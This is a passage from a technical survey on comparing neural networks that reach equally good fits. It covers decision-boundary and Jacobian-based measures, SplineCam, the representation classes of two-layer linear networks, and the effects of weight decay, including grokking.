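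A second version of the measure captures how much the boundary depends on the training set. Lei and colleagues trained networks on a fraction of the examples and measured their disagreement with networks trained on all of them. The definition calls for the subset that best reproduces the boundary, but nobody can try every subset, so they ranked the examples by estimated importance. They trained 1,000 networks for this experiment. The larger the full training set, the faster disagreement fell as the fraction grew.

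### Class regions on a plane through three images

An average doesn't show where two networks differ. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, draw the regions that a network assigns to each class. They take three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and consider every image of the form

x = x₁ + s(x₂ − x₁) + t(x₃ − x₁)

These images form a plane. Setting s and t to zero gives the first image, and setting s to one half and t to zero gives an even blend of the first two. The network classifies the blend at each point on a grid of s and t values, and the point's colour shows the label. Drawing the same plane for another network shows where the two networks assign different labels.

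Starting from real images matters because a plane through images made of random pixels would tend to show a single colour. Somepalli and colleagues proved that a network whose output doesn't change too steeply gives nearly the same output for almost all such images, and the effect gets stronger as the number of pixels grows.

A drawing can show how the two families of exclusive-or networks differ away from the training points. Their inputs have two coordinates, so a drawing of the plane through any three training points covers the whole input space. The first family assigns label 0 to a diagonal band from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the second assigns label 1 to a band along the other diagonal. Their prediction disagreement is therefore 0% on the four training points but 50% on points spread evenly over the square.

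Somepalli and colleagues found that, for photographs, repeated runs of one architecture gave similar plots of the decision regions, while different architectures gave visibly different ones. Such comparisons cover a tiny sample of the possible planes, since each plane is defined by three images and 50,000 images can form about 21 trillion sets of three. Most points on a plane are blends that look like double exposures, so a difference there may never affect how an ordinary photograph is classified.

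### The input Jacobian and geometric complexity

Two networks can give the same labels even if the scores of one change much more steeply as the input changes. The input Jacobian J(x) describes this steepness at a single input x. For a network with d input values and k outputs, it is a k × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input value j increases.

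Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared size of this table over the n points of a dataset:

GC = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²

Here ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, and the outputs are the logits. For a linear function Ax + b, the Jacobian is A everywhere, so the geometric complexity is the sum of the squared entries of A for any dataset. A constant function has zero geometric complexity.

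A ReLU network is linear in pieces. In piece r it computes Aᵣx + bᵣ, with a different table Aᵣ for each piece. If nᵣ of the data points fall in that piece, then

GC = Σᵣ (nᵣ/n) ‖Aᵣ‖²

Suppose a network with one input and one output has slope 1 below zero and slope 3 above it. If three quarters of the data points are below zero, its geometric complexity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. A smaller batch gives the same value if the same proportion of its points falls on each side of zero, so researchers can estimate the measure during training with little computation.

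The Lipschitz constant also measures steepness, but in the worst case over all inputs. It is the smallest number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. In the example, L is 3. Adding a piece with slope 100 where there is no data would raise L to 100 and leave the geometric complexity at 3. Geometric complexity is at most L² times the smaller of d and k, so a low Lipschitz constant guarantees a low geometric complexity, but not the reverse. Researchers can compute the geometric complexity of a neural network exactly but usually have only loose upper bounds on its Lipschitz constant.

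Geometric complexity depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged but multiplies the geometric complexity by 100. Even two networks with identical probabilities can differ in geometric complexity, because adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit changes the Jacobian but not the softmax output. Dherin and colleagues found that weight decay and several other regularisers lower geometric complexity, but a lower value could simply reflect smaller logits. Comparing networks at the same training loss reduces this problem.

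### Variation between the training points

Suppose the training targets are 0 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The zero function, sin(2πx) and 1 − cos(4πx) all fit them perfectly.

| Function | Slope | Geometric complexity at the three points | Integral of squared slope from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin(2πx) | 2π cos(2πx) | 4π², about 39.5 | 2π², about 19.7 |
| 1 − cos(4πx) | 4π sin(4πx) | 0 | 8π², about 79 |

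A measure of complexity taken only at the training points can miss variation between them. The third function is flat at all three training points, so by such a measure it looks as simple as the zero function. Between those points, it twice rises to 2 and falls back. Its squared slope over the whole interval is four times that of the sine, although the sine is the most complex of the three functions when measured at the training points.

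Extra points don't always help. The third function is flat at its peaks, at 0.25 and 0.75, so its geometric complexity is still zero when measured at five evenly spaced points. With nine, it rises to about 70. Random points avoid this kind of coincidence. If they are drawn from the data distribution and the function was chosen without reference to them, geometric complexity is an unbiased estimate of the average squared slope over that distribution. A trained function has been fitted to its training points, so fresh inputs give a safer estimate, and they need no labels.

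Half the integral in the last column is the Dirichlet energy, a standard measure of how much a function varies. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021) relates it to the length of the function's graph. For gentle slopes, the length is roughly the width of the interval plus the Dirichlet energy. The approximation fails for steep functions such as the sine above, where it gives 10.9 but the actual length is about 4.2.

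The same paper describes a network with three layers of 300 units, trained on ten points. The network could have produced thousands of linear pieces, but its graph was close to the shortest path through the points. Unneeded swings like those of 1 − cos(4πx) are therefore possible but not typical, at least for a network with one input. A researcher can check for them by plotting the function when there is one input, but with thousands of inputs there are far too many combinations of values to check.

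### Linear regions and SplineCam

The pieces of a ReLU network are its linear regions. A region is a set of neighbouring inputs that switch the same hidden units on and off. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, introduced a method that finds all the regions on a flat, bounded slice of the input space. It doesn't sample points, so it can't miss a small region between them. The method works layer by layer:

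1. Choose a polygon on a plane, for example one that contains three images.
2. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in that plane. Find where these lines cross each other and the edges of the polygon, then trace the pieces they enclose.
3. Within each piece, the first layer is linear, so units in the second layer also switch along straight lines there. Calculate these lines from the weights and cut the piece again.
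4. Repeat for the remaining layers. In a network with two labels, the decision boundary within each final piece is the straight line where the labels tie.

The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, since 1,000 lines can cut a polygon into as many as 500,501 pieces. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find about 132,000 regions for an untrained network with 8,002 input values and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and about 7 minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights. The method requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. In their VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues replaced the layers that take the maximum of neighbouring values with simpler averaging layers.

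SplineCam can also generate images that lie exactly on the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and found that some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place. Test accuracy wouldn't have shown this unless a test image happened to fall nearby.

The number of regions describes the function less directly than the decision boundary does. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the output, but it still adds a line to the plot of regions. Two networks that compute the same function must therefore have the same decision boundary, but they can have different region counts.

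### Comparing activation regions

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposed a measure based on the same switching of units. Each hidden unit has an activation region, which is the set of inputs that turn it on. The distance between two units, one from each network, is

distance = 1 − (inputs that turn both on) / (inputs that turn at least one on)

As in one-to-one matching, each unit is paired with a different unit in the other layer. The distance between the layers is the average distance between paired units, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change the distance between the layers.

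To test the measure, Kutomanov trained two networks with 32 hidden ReLU units to classify points as inside or outside an ellipse. He spread 16,000 points over a 20-by-20 square. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 99%. The ellipse covers only 9.4% of the square, so a network that always output "outside" would score about 91%. Two networks with 99% accuracy can also classify up to 2% of the points differently, an area about a fifth the size of the ellipse.

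The reported distance between the two hidden layers was 0.1696, where 0 means identical activation regions. That figure uses short summaries of each unit's activity to save time. Using the full activity lists instead gave 0.1560. The 32 distances Kutomanov lists for individual pairs average about 0.18 in both versions, so the totals are only approximate. The pair distances ranged from 0.004, almost a perfect match, to 0.83.

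Kutomanov interprets the result as fairly high functional similarity. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of networks and has no baseline from unrelated layers. With 32 units to choose from and only two input values, many units would have a close match by chance. Despite its name, the measure compares internal activity and ignores the output weights, so like the other measures of this kind, it can give a perfect score to two networks with different outputs.

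### Cost and coverage

Most of these measures can also be used on out-of-distribution inputs, such as corrupted photographs, if the researcher supplies them. In the table, a forward pass means computing a network's outputs for one input, and a backward pass means computing how one output changes with each input value.

| Measure | What it costs | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction disagreement | One forward pass per input for each network | The chosen test inputs |
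| Decision-boundary variability | A complete training run for every seed, then forward passes | Inputs drawn from, or imitating, the data distribution |
| Class regions on a plane | 2,500 forward passes for a 50 × 50 grid | Blends of three images |
| Geometric complexity | Up to one backward pass per output for each input, with access to the weights | The immediate surroundings of the chosen data points |
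| SplineCam | Seconds to minutes per slice, with access to the weights | Every point on a bounded two-dimensional slice |
| Activation-region distance | Hidden activity on thousands of inputs, or millions for large layers, then matching the units | The chosen probe inputs |

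## What can be proved in two-layer linear networks

A two-layer network with no activation function can compute only linear functions, but many different hidden representations can produce the same function. The mathematics is simple enough that Braun and colleagues could describe all of these representations for networks that reach the lowest possible training error. They also worked out which solutions have hidden activity that reflects the task, and which kinds of noise favour those solutions.

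### The condition for a best fit

The network multiplies an input x by a table of input weights W₁, then multiplies the result by a table of output weights W₂:

hidden activity = W₁x, output = W₂W₁x

The loss is half the average squared distance between the outputs and the targets y. It depends on the weights only through the product M = W₂W₁, so finding the best M is ordinary linear regression. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

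MC = D, where C is the average of xxᵀ and D is the average of yxᵀ

over the training examples. In words, the errors that remain must be uncorrelated with every input value.

Laurent and von Brecht proved in 2018 that every local minimum of such a network's loss meets this condition if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Training can still stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

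Take a network with three input values, two hidden units and one output. Its four training examples combine x₁ = ±1 with x₂ = ±1, x₃ is always 0, and the target is x₁. If M has entries m₁, m₂ and m₃, the condition requires m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0 but leaves m₃ free. The three input values illustrate the three kinds of input direction in the analysis:

- **Relevant** directions vary in the training data and affect the best linear prediction, like x₁.
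- **Irrelevant** directions vary in the training data, but the best linear prediction ignores them, like x₂.
- **Unobserved** directions are zero in every training example, like x₃.

In real data, a direction is usually a weighted combination of input values. A linear network never has more relevant directions than outputs, so one that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes has at most ten. Most of what varies in the images is irrelevant in this sense.

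### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues call every pair of weight tables that meets the condition a general linear solution. They then define three narrower classes, each containing the best fits that minimise one further quantity. In the table below, X is the table of training inputs, with one input per column, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The last three columns give one member of each class for the example.

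| Class | Also minimises | Hidden units | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | x₁ + 2x₃ and 3x₂ | 1 and 0 | x₁ + 2x₃ |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | x₁ and 3x₂ | 1 and 0 | x₁ |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | 0.71x₁ + x₃ and 0 | 1.41 and 0 | x₁ + 1.41x₃ |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | x₁ and 0 | 1 and 0 | x₁ |

A least-squares solution computes the smallest linear function that fits the training data, so its output ignores input directions absent from that data. This restricts the product of the two weight matrices but barely constrains either matrix separately. A minimum representation-norm solution minimises the combined size of its hidden activity on the training inputs and its output weights. Since x₃ is zero in training, its weight adds nothing to that activity and can take any value. A minimum weight-norm solution minimises the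 combined size of all the weights, so it also sets the weight on x₃ to zero.

The classes overlap. Every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution, but a minimum representation-norm solution need not be, as the table shows.

### Solutions with almost any similarity matrix

In a general or least-squares solution, the hidden layer can stretch, shrink or mix the relevant signals in the training inputs in any way that the output weights can undo. It can also carry irrelevant signals of any size. In the example, changing the factor 3 in front of x₂ to 0 or 1,000 would greatly change the similarity matrix without changing the output.

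Irrelevant signals can overlap with the relevant ones if the output weights can cancel them. If the hidden units are x₁ + x₂ and x₂, output weights of 1 and −1 recover x₁. If x₁ + x₂ is the only hidden unit, no output weight can recover x₁. The general theorem limits how many irrelevant directions can mix with the relevant signals. Least-squares solutions must cancel unobserved directions in the same way, but the training inputs are zero along those directions, so this doesn't restrict the hidden activity they produce.

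Braun and colleagues demonstrated the freedom with 16 items arranged in a branching hierarchy. Each item's input was a random list of 16 numbers, and its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros giving its place in the hierarchy. The target for a pea, for example, marked it as alive and a plant, but not an animal. The hidden layer had 16 units, so its activity for all the items formed a 16-by-16 grid. They chose starting weights that made this grid look like a picture of an elephant, then ran gradient descent on both layers until the network reached a best fit. The resulting similarity matrix had a clear structure that did not match the hierarchy.

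A representation is called task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which of the equally good weight settings the network has, and task-specific if the training data fully determine that matrix.

### Solutions with exactly one similarity matrix

Both minimum-norm classes have task-specific representations. Irrelevant signals would increase the hidden activity or the weights without improving the fit, so these solutions have none. The sizes of the two layers must also balance. At a minimum,

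- minimum representation-norm: W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁XXᵀW₁ᵀ
- minimum weight-norm: W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ

The second condition, the balance condition, is the many-unit version of a = b in the two-weight network. Without it, any invertible matrix Q gives another solution, because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. The condition restricts Q to rotating or reflecting the hidden activity. Individual units can still respond in many ways, but the similarity between the hidden responses to any two inputs is fixed.

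In the hierarchy task, the hidden activity of both minimum-norm solutions looked random. But the similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution showed the hierarchy, with items closer together in the hierarchy having higher similarity. The similarity matrix of the minimum weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with similarities between the random input lists.

The formulas for the two matrices explain this difference. A square root here means the symmetric table, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the original when multiplied by itself. If Ŷ is the table of the network's outputs on the training inputs and M is the least-squares function, then

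- minimum representation-norm: (ŶᵀŶ)^½
- minimum weight-norm: Xᵀ(MᵀM)^½X

The first depends on the inputs only through the outputs. The second also depends on how the inputs are encoded.

Suppose a network must copy two uncorrelated input values, one always ±1 and the other always ±3. The minimum weight-norm solution can use a weight of 1 for each value in both layers, so its hidden signals have variances of 1 and 9. The minimum representation-norm solution gives the larger value a smaller input weight and a larger output weight than the smaller value. With four training examples, its hidden variances are 0.5 and 1.5, so their ratio is 3 instead of 9.

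The difference disappears if the inputs are whitened, that is, rescaled and rotated until they are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. In the copying example, both values become ±1, and the hidden variances are 1 and 1 in one solution and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Braun and colleagues state that the two classes are then identical. Because the definition of C averages over n examples, their similarity matrices actually differ by a constant factor of √n, but this does not affect CKA or the correlation between two matrices.

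### What noise selects

If all these solutions fit equally well, some other advantage, possibly resistance to noise, must explain why trained networks often develop representations that reflect their task.

Add independent random noise of variance σ² to every input value. The output then changes by M times the noise. Because the noise averages zero, it adds no error that depends on the target, and the expected loss rises by

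(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

The expected loss under input noise depends only on the function that the network computes. Among the networks that best fit the training data, the least-squares solutions, and only those, therefore have the lowest expected loss. Their hidden representations can still differ. For example, a large irrelevant signal in the hidden layer doesn't make a network more sensitive to input noise, as long as the signal doesn't reach the output.

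Noise in the weights has a different effect. Write E₁ and E₂ for the random changes to the two weight tables. The output for an input x then changes by

W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x + E₂E₁x

Large output weights amplify the first term, and large hidden activity amplifies the second. The third doesn't depend on the solution. With the noise variance set to 1/‖X‖² for input weights and 1/(number of outputs) for output weights, the expected loss rises by

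(1/2n) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

The variable part is exactly what minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so weight noise selects that class and fixes the similarity matrix. Other noise variances change only the scale of the matrix. For the networks in the earlier table, with input noise of variance 1, the increases are:

| Class of the example network | Increase from input noise | Increase from weight noise |
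|---|---|---|
| General | 2.5 | 5.38 |
| Least-squares | 0.5 | 5.38 |
| Minimum representation-norm | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Minimum weight-norm | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The first two networks do badly under weight noise because of the hidden unit 3x₂. Its output weight is zero, but any change to that weight adds a large irrelevant signal to the output. The minimum representation-norm network tolerates weight noise best but is vulnerable to input noise, which makes x₃ vary.

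With both kinds of noise and whitened inputs, the best solutions again have task-specific representations. Without whitening, the two kinds of noise interact, and the best solution depends on the input statistics in a way that Braun and colleagues did not work out explicitly. They suggest that resistance to weight noise could explain why separate networks, and even brains, develop similar representations. Training could produce this resistance directly or through regularisers that favour small weights. They present this resistance as one possible bias of learning, which researchers have to justify in each case.

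### Why error on a second dataset doesn't help

These networks can perform well on new data without a representation that reflects the task. All best fits compute the same function on the directions that the training data covered, so they make the same errors on any new data confined to those directions. If the new data also vary in unobserved directions, the errors depend on what the function does there. Braun and colleagues derive the best choice of function in those directions for any given second dataset. This choice constrains only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden activity on the original inputs can vary as much as before.

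In the example, suppose x₃ varies in the second dataset and the right answer is x₁ + 2x₃. The network labelled general is correct on every input, and the one labelled least-squares is wrong whenever x₃ isn't zero. Both have the same hidden activity on the original training inputs, so a researcher who recorded only that activity could not tell which network would do better on the second dataset.

### Consequences for regression and RSA

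Braun and colleagues examined how this freedom affects two common similarity measures. They used small random tasks with six input values, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. Starting from one solution, they repeatedly changed the weights at random while keeping the network within its class, and compared the hidden activity of pairs of the resulting networks.

When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's, the class of solution mattered more than whether the two networks computed the same function. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions predicted other networks' activity best, followed by minimum representation-norm and then minimum weight-norm solutions. When the functions were the same, task-specific activity was easy to predict from either kind of network, but task-agnostic activity was hard to predict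 from a task-specific network. The same asymmetry appeared between A and B in the four-input example.

The cause is the number of independent signals in each hidden layer. In these tasks, a least-squares solution usually has four and a minimum-norm solution has two. Each unit's activity consists of four numbers, one per training example, so regression on four independent signals can reproduce any other unit's activity exactly. Even with more examples, if a hidden layer preserves every direction in which the inputs vary, regression can reconstruct the inputs from it, and therefore the activity of any other linear network given those inputs. A high R² may then show only that the predicting network has kept a lot of information about its inputs.

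RSA scores varied unpredictably with the weights when either network was task-agnostic, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function did not match perfectly, because each class has its own similarity matrix. RSA therefore reliably indicates whether two networks compute the same function only if both belong to the same task-specific class.

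These simulations illustrate the theorems but don't measure how large the problem is in practice. Four inputs give only six pairwise distances, and a correlation over six numbers can swing widely after small changes. Braun and colleagues leave a systematic study to later work.

They also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activity at the start of a random walk. The decoder soon gave wrong answers because it stayed fixed while the hidden activity changed. The network itself remained correct because its output weights changed along with the hidden activity. Neuroscientists have observed that the brain activity evoked by a stimulus can drift over time while behaviour stays the same, and movement among equally good solutions is one possible explanation.

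### ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits

No complete description of the best fits exists for ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues tested whether similar freedom exists in practice. They started from small weights and trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

In the first test, the researchers altered a trained network until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted label to stay the same for every training image. This is a looser requirement than preserving the function, because the scores behind the labels and the answers to new images could still change. In a further test, they used only changes that preserved the function exactly and could still make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

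To study noise, they trained networks from eight random initialisations and made four altered versions of each. The scaled version has rescaled hidden units, the nuisance version has added units whose outgoing weights are zero, the duplicate version has duplicated units, and the input-null version has different input weights in directions in which the training images have no component.

Only the input-null networks did worse than the originals under input noise. Under weight noise, they did as well as the originals, while the test error of the other three rose faster. The linear theory predicts this pattern, because input-null changes alter the function in unobserved directions, while the other changes only enlarge the hidden activity or unbalance the layers.

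The duplicate networks were more robust to weight noise than the scaled and nuisance networks, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. The linear formula shows a similar effect. Duplicating a unit doubles its contribution to ‖W₁X‖² but halves its contribution to ‖W₂‖², whereas adding a nuisance unit increases the first term without reducing the second.

### Which solutions training reaches

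The theory describes which solutions exist, whatever method finds them. It doesn't predict how often training reaches each class of solution, and other work on linear networks shows that this depends on the starting weights and the noise in training.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, analysed gradient descent with extremely small steps and whitened inputs. They considered networks whose starting weights satisfy

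W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity table and λ is a single number measuring the imbalance between the layers. The imbalance then stays fixed during training, like a² − b² in the two-weight network. When λ is 0, a network that reaches a best fit is a minimum weight-norm solution. Otherwise, the hidden similarity matrix depends on the starting weights. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which the first output should equal the first input and the second output should be three times the second input. If a direction has slope s, its hidden variance ends at √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2:

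| λ | Hidden variance for slope 1 | Hidden variance for slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20.05 | 20.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

All three networks compute the same function. With λ = −20, the hidden layer represents the two directions almost equally, as in the inputs. With λ = 20, the ratio between them is close to 9, as in the outputs.

Training with small batches and non-negligible step sizes adds a further preference for some solutions over others. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer linear networks to copy their inputs, with random noise added to the target labels. In the one-dimensional case, the two weights drifted until they were equal, as they also do in the two-weight network when it is trained with small batches. The label noise causes the smallest gradients on average when the weights are equal.

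With several outputs, the result depended on how the noise was spread among them. The theory predicts that the hidden variance in each direction will be the square root of the noise variance in that direction, and the trained networks matched this prediction closely. For example, if two outputs have noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the hidden variances are 1.26 and 0.63. Both minimum-norm classes would make the two hidden variances equal in this task. Training led to a single similarity matrix that belongs to neither class and depends on noise that has no effect on the best function.

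Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied an objective that adds this preference for small gradients to the loss. They proved that its global minima all have the same representation, up to rotation and scale, even in linear networks of different widths and depths. Almost none of the solutions that minimise the loss alone have this property. The proof requires label noise that is independent of the input, and it doesn't show that training reaches these minima. Weight decay breaks the agreement if two networks receive differently encoded inputs. This is consistent with the fact that the minimum weight-norm matrix depends on the encoding.

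The evidence from ReLU networks is limited in a similar way, because Braun and colleagues made the expanded networks by editing trained ones. Their experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce similar networks. They had trained the original networks from small starting weights, and they classed the representations in those networks as task-specific.

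## Penalties on weights and activity

Weight decay is one of the most widely used explicit regularisers. In two-layer linear networks, it selects solutions whose hidden similarity matrix is fixed by the task data. In ReLU networks, it also affects how many hidden units stay active and what function the network computes between its training points. Other penalties push individual weights to exactly zero or make neighbouring units behave alike.

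### The L2 penalty on a ReLU unit

Take a single hidden ReLU unit. Let p be the size of its incoming weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, and let q be the size of its outgoing weights. The unit adds ½(p² + q²) to half the squared norm. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's function unchanged but alters this cost to

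½(c²p² + q²/c²) = ½(cp − q/c)² + pq

The squared term is zero when the two sizes are equal, so the lowest cost that rescaling can reach is pq. For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and one outgoing weight of 0.2 has a cost of 12.52. Rescaling with c = 0.2 changes the incoming weights to (0.6, 0.8) and the outgoing weight to 1, which reduces the cost to 5 × 0.2 = 1.

The product pq is also the unit's strength, because the unit computes the same function as one with incoming weights of size 1 and outgoing weights of size pq. When the L2 penalty is at its minimum, each unit therefore contributes to it in proportion to the unit's strength, not the square of its strength. A penalty proportional to absolute size is called an L1 penalty.

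The difference between an L1 penalty and a squared penalty on a unit's strength matters most for weak units. Suppose that a unit's strength s would be t > 0 without a penalty, and that the loss is ½(s − t)². An L1 penalty of λs moves the best strength to t − λ, or to zero if t is smaller than λ. A squared penalty of ½λs² moves it to t/(1 + λ), which is never zero. With λ = 0.1, a unit with t = 1 ends at 0.9 under the L1 penalty and about 0.91 under the squared penalty, while a unit with t = 0.05 ends at 0 under the L1 penalty and about 0.045 under the squared penalty. Weight decay squares the individual weights, but it can still switch off whole units because it can act as an L1 penalty on their strength.

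The penalty also limits how many active units a network needs. With one output and n training examples, at least one of the best solutions has at most n active units, however wide the layer is. If more than n units are active, their activities on the n examples must be linearly dependent, so strength can move between units without changing any training output. The penalty changes at a constant rate during such a move, so it doesn't rise in at least one direction. Continuing in that direction eventually brings some unit's strength to zero, and repeating this leaves at most n active units.

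That argument doesn't mean every best solution has few units. Two identical units of strength 0.5 incur the same penalty as one unit of strength 1, so weight decay doesn't favour merging duplicates. Moving strength between units that are not identical can change the output on inputs away from the training data.

Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, point out that the norm of the weights does not measure the size of the function, because units can be reordered and rescaled without changing the function. Minimising over rescalings, as above, removes part of this ambiguity, but different sets of units can still compute the same function with different penalties. They prove that computing any norm of the function from the weights of a ReLU network with four or more layers is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every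 network. Instead, they penalise an estimate of the function's size, which they get by averaging its squared output over sampled inputs.

### The shape of the function with one input

In a network with one input and one output, each hidden unit adds a kink to the graph, where the slope changes by the unit's strength. If the penalty leaves out the biases, as it does in many implementations, weight decay penalises the total bending, which is the sum of the absolute changes in slope.

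Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). All three of these functions fit them exactly:

| Function | Total bending | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No function can fit these points with less bending than 2, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. The third function has an unnecessary bump between 0 and 1 and costs three times as much. The first function joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which makes it a linear spline. Joining the points in this way always gives the least possible bending, but other functions can tie with it, as the second does here. (The slopes at the two ends can add to the cost, because the network has to build even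 a straight line out of ReLU units. They add nothing in this example.)

Weight decay therefore rules out the bump but does not determine the value at 1.5. Including the biases in the penalty breaks the tie. The incoming weights of ReLU(x − k) then have size √(1 + k²), so the penalty is 3.65 for the first function and 3.61 for the second. Whether the biases are penalised, which papers rarely discuss, can thus determine which function has the lowest penalty.

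Bending also captures variation that geometric complexity can miss. The function 1 − cos(4πx) has zero geometric complexity when measured at 0, 0.5 and 1, but its total bending between 0 and 1 is 32π, or about 101. A network would therefore need large weights to imitate it.

### Layers followed by batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean activity over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. If a layer's incoming weights double, its activity before normalisation doubles too, and the normalisation cancels the change. Shrinking these weights therefore lowers the L2 penalty without changing the function. Because the outgoing weights don't have to grow to compensate, the argument that L2 acts as a penalty on whole units doesn't apply to the incoming weights.

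Weight decay affects such a layer mainly by changing how fast it learns. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, because the same small change alters their direction twice as much. Each step is then twice as large and the weights are half as large, so the step turns them through four times the angle.

Scaling the weights doesn't change the loss, so each gradient step is at right angles to the weights and makes them slightly longer. Weight decay shortens them by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. The two effects balance when each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians. For a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. Without decay, the weights keep growing and each step turns them less.

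Weight decay can still change which solution a network with normalisation layers reaches, because it changes the effective step size, which acts as an implicit regulariser. Layers with no normalisation after them, usually including the last, are also subject to the ordinary L2 penalty. When weight decay changes the solution, the cause may therefore differ from layer to layer.

### Geometric complexity under three penalties

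Dherin and colleagues tested whether common penalties make the learned function less steep. They trained the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with one of three penalties at a time:

- **L2:** the sum of the squared weights.
- **Spectral:** half the sum, over layers, of the square of the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input.
- **Flatness:** the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, which favours regions where the loss changes slowly.

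The experiments used six penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1, with three seeds for each. Geometric complexity, the average squared steepness of the logits at the training points, fell as each penalty grew stronger. The pattern was the same for fully connected networks trained on MNIST and for ResNet18 trained with two other optimisers.

In a plain ReLU network, the Jacobian at an input is the product of the layers' weight matrices, leaving out inactive units, so smaller weights tend to make it smaller. This explanation of the L2 result doesn't apply directly to ResNet18, where batch normalisation cancels the effect of many weights' size.

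The researchers recorded each network's geometric complexity when its test accuracy was highest, not at a fixed training loss. Stronger penalties usually worsen the fit, which can reduce steepness by itself. In the two-weight network, for example, only one function fits the data perfectly, so an L2 penalty of 0.1 lowers the geometric complexity from 16 to 15.2 by worsening the fit. The strongest L2 penalty in the ResNet18 experiment was 20 times the one Dherin and colleagues used in separate runs tuned for accuracy, though weaker penalties of up to 0.01 also reduced geometric complexity. The results apply to the network that a user would select by test accuracy, but they do not show how much of the reduction would remain if the networks fitted the training data equally well.

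Their experiments on step size and batch size came closer to a matched comparison, because every run reached a training loss of about zero. Larger steps and smaller batches both gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, though batch size had no clear effect with the Adam optimiser. A finite step of size h acts roughly as if the loss included h/4 times the flatness penalty, so the step-size result agrees with the earlier one. The match is still imperfect because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches exactly zero. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so two networks with a loss near zero can have logits of quite different sizes.

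Dherin and colleagues also penalised geometric complexity directly, and test accuracy rose on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiment used one seed per penalty strength and stopped before accuracy peaked, because the penalty required a lot of computation.

### Modular addition and grokking

Weight decay can change a network's function drastically even after training accuracy reaches 100%. The standard example is addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113 like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. A network trained on 40% of them can score 100% on those pairs either by memorising the answers, in which case it scores about 1% on the rest, or by learning the rule, in which case it scores 100% on the rest too.

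Networks trained with weight decay often memorise first and learn the rule much later. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network computes its answers. It represents the two numbers a and b as angles and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

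for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, whether or not the pair was in the training data.

A common explanation is that the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does to give equally confident answers. Once the network fits its training pairs, the loss has little effect on the weights, and weight decay gradually moves them towards the solution with smaller weights.

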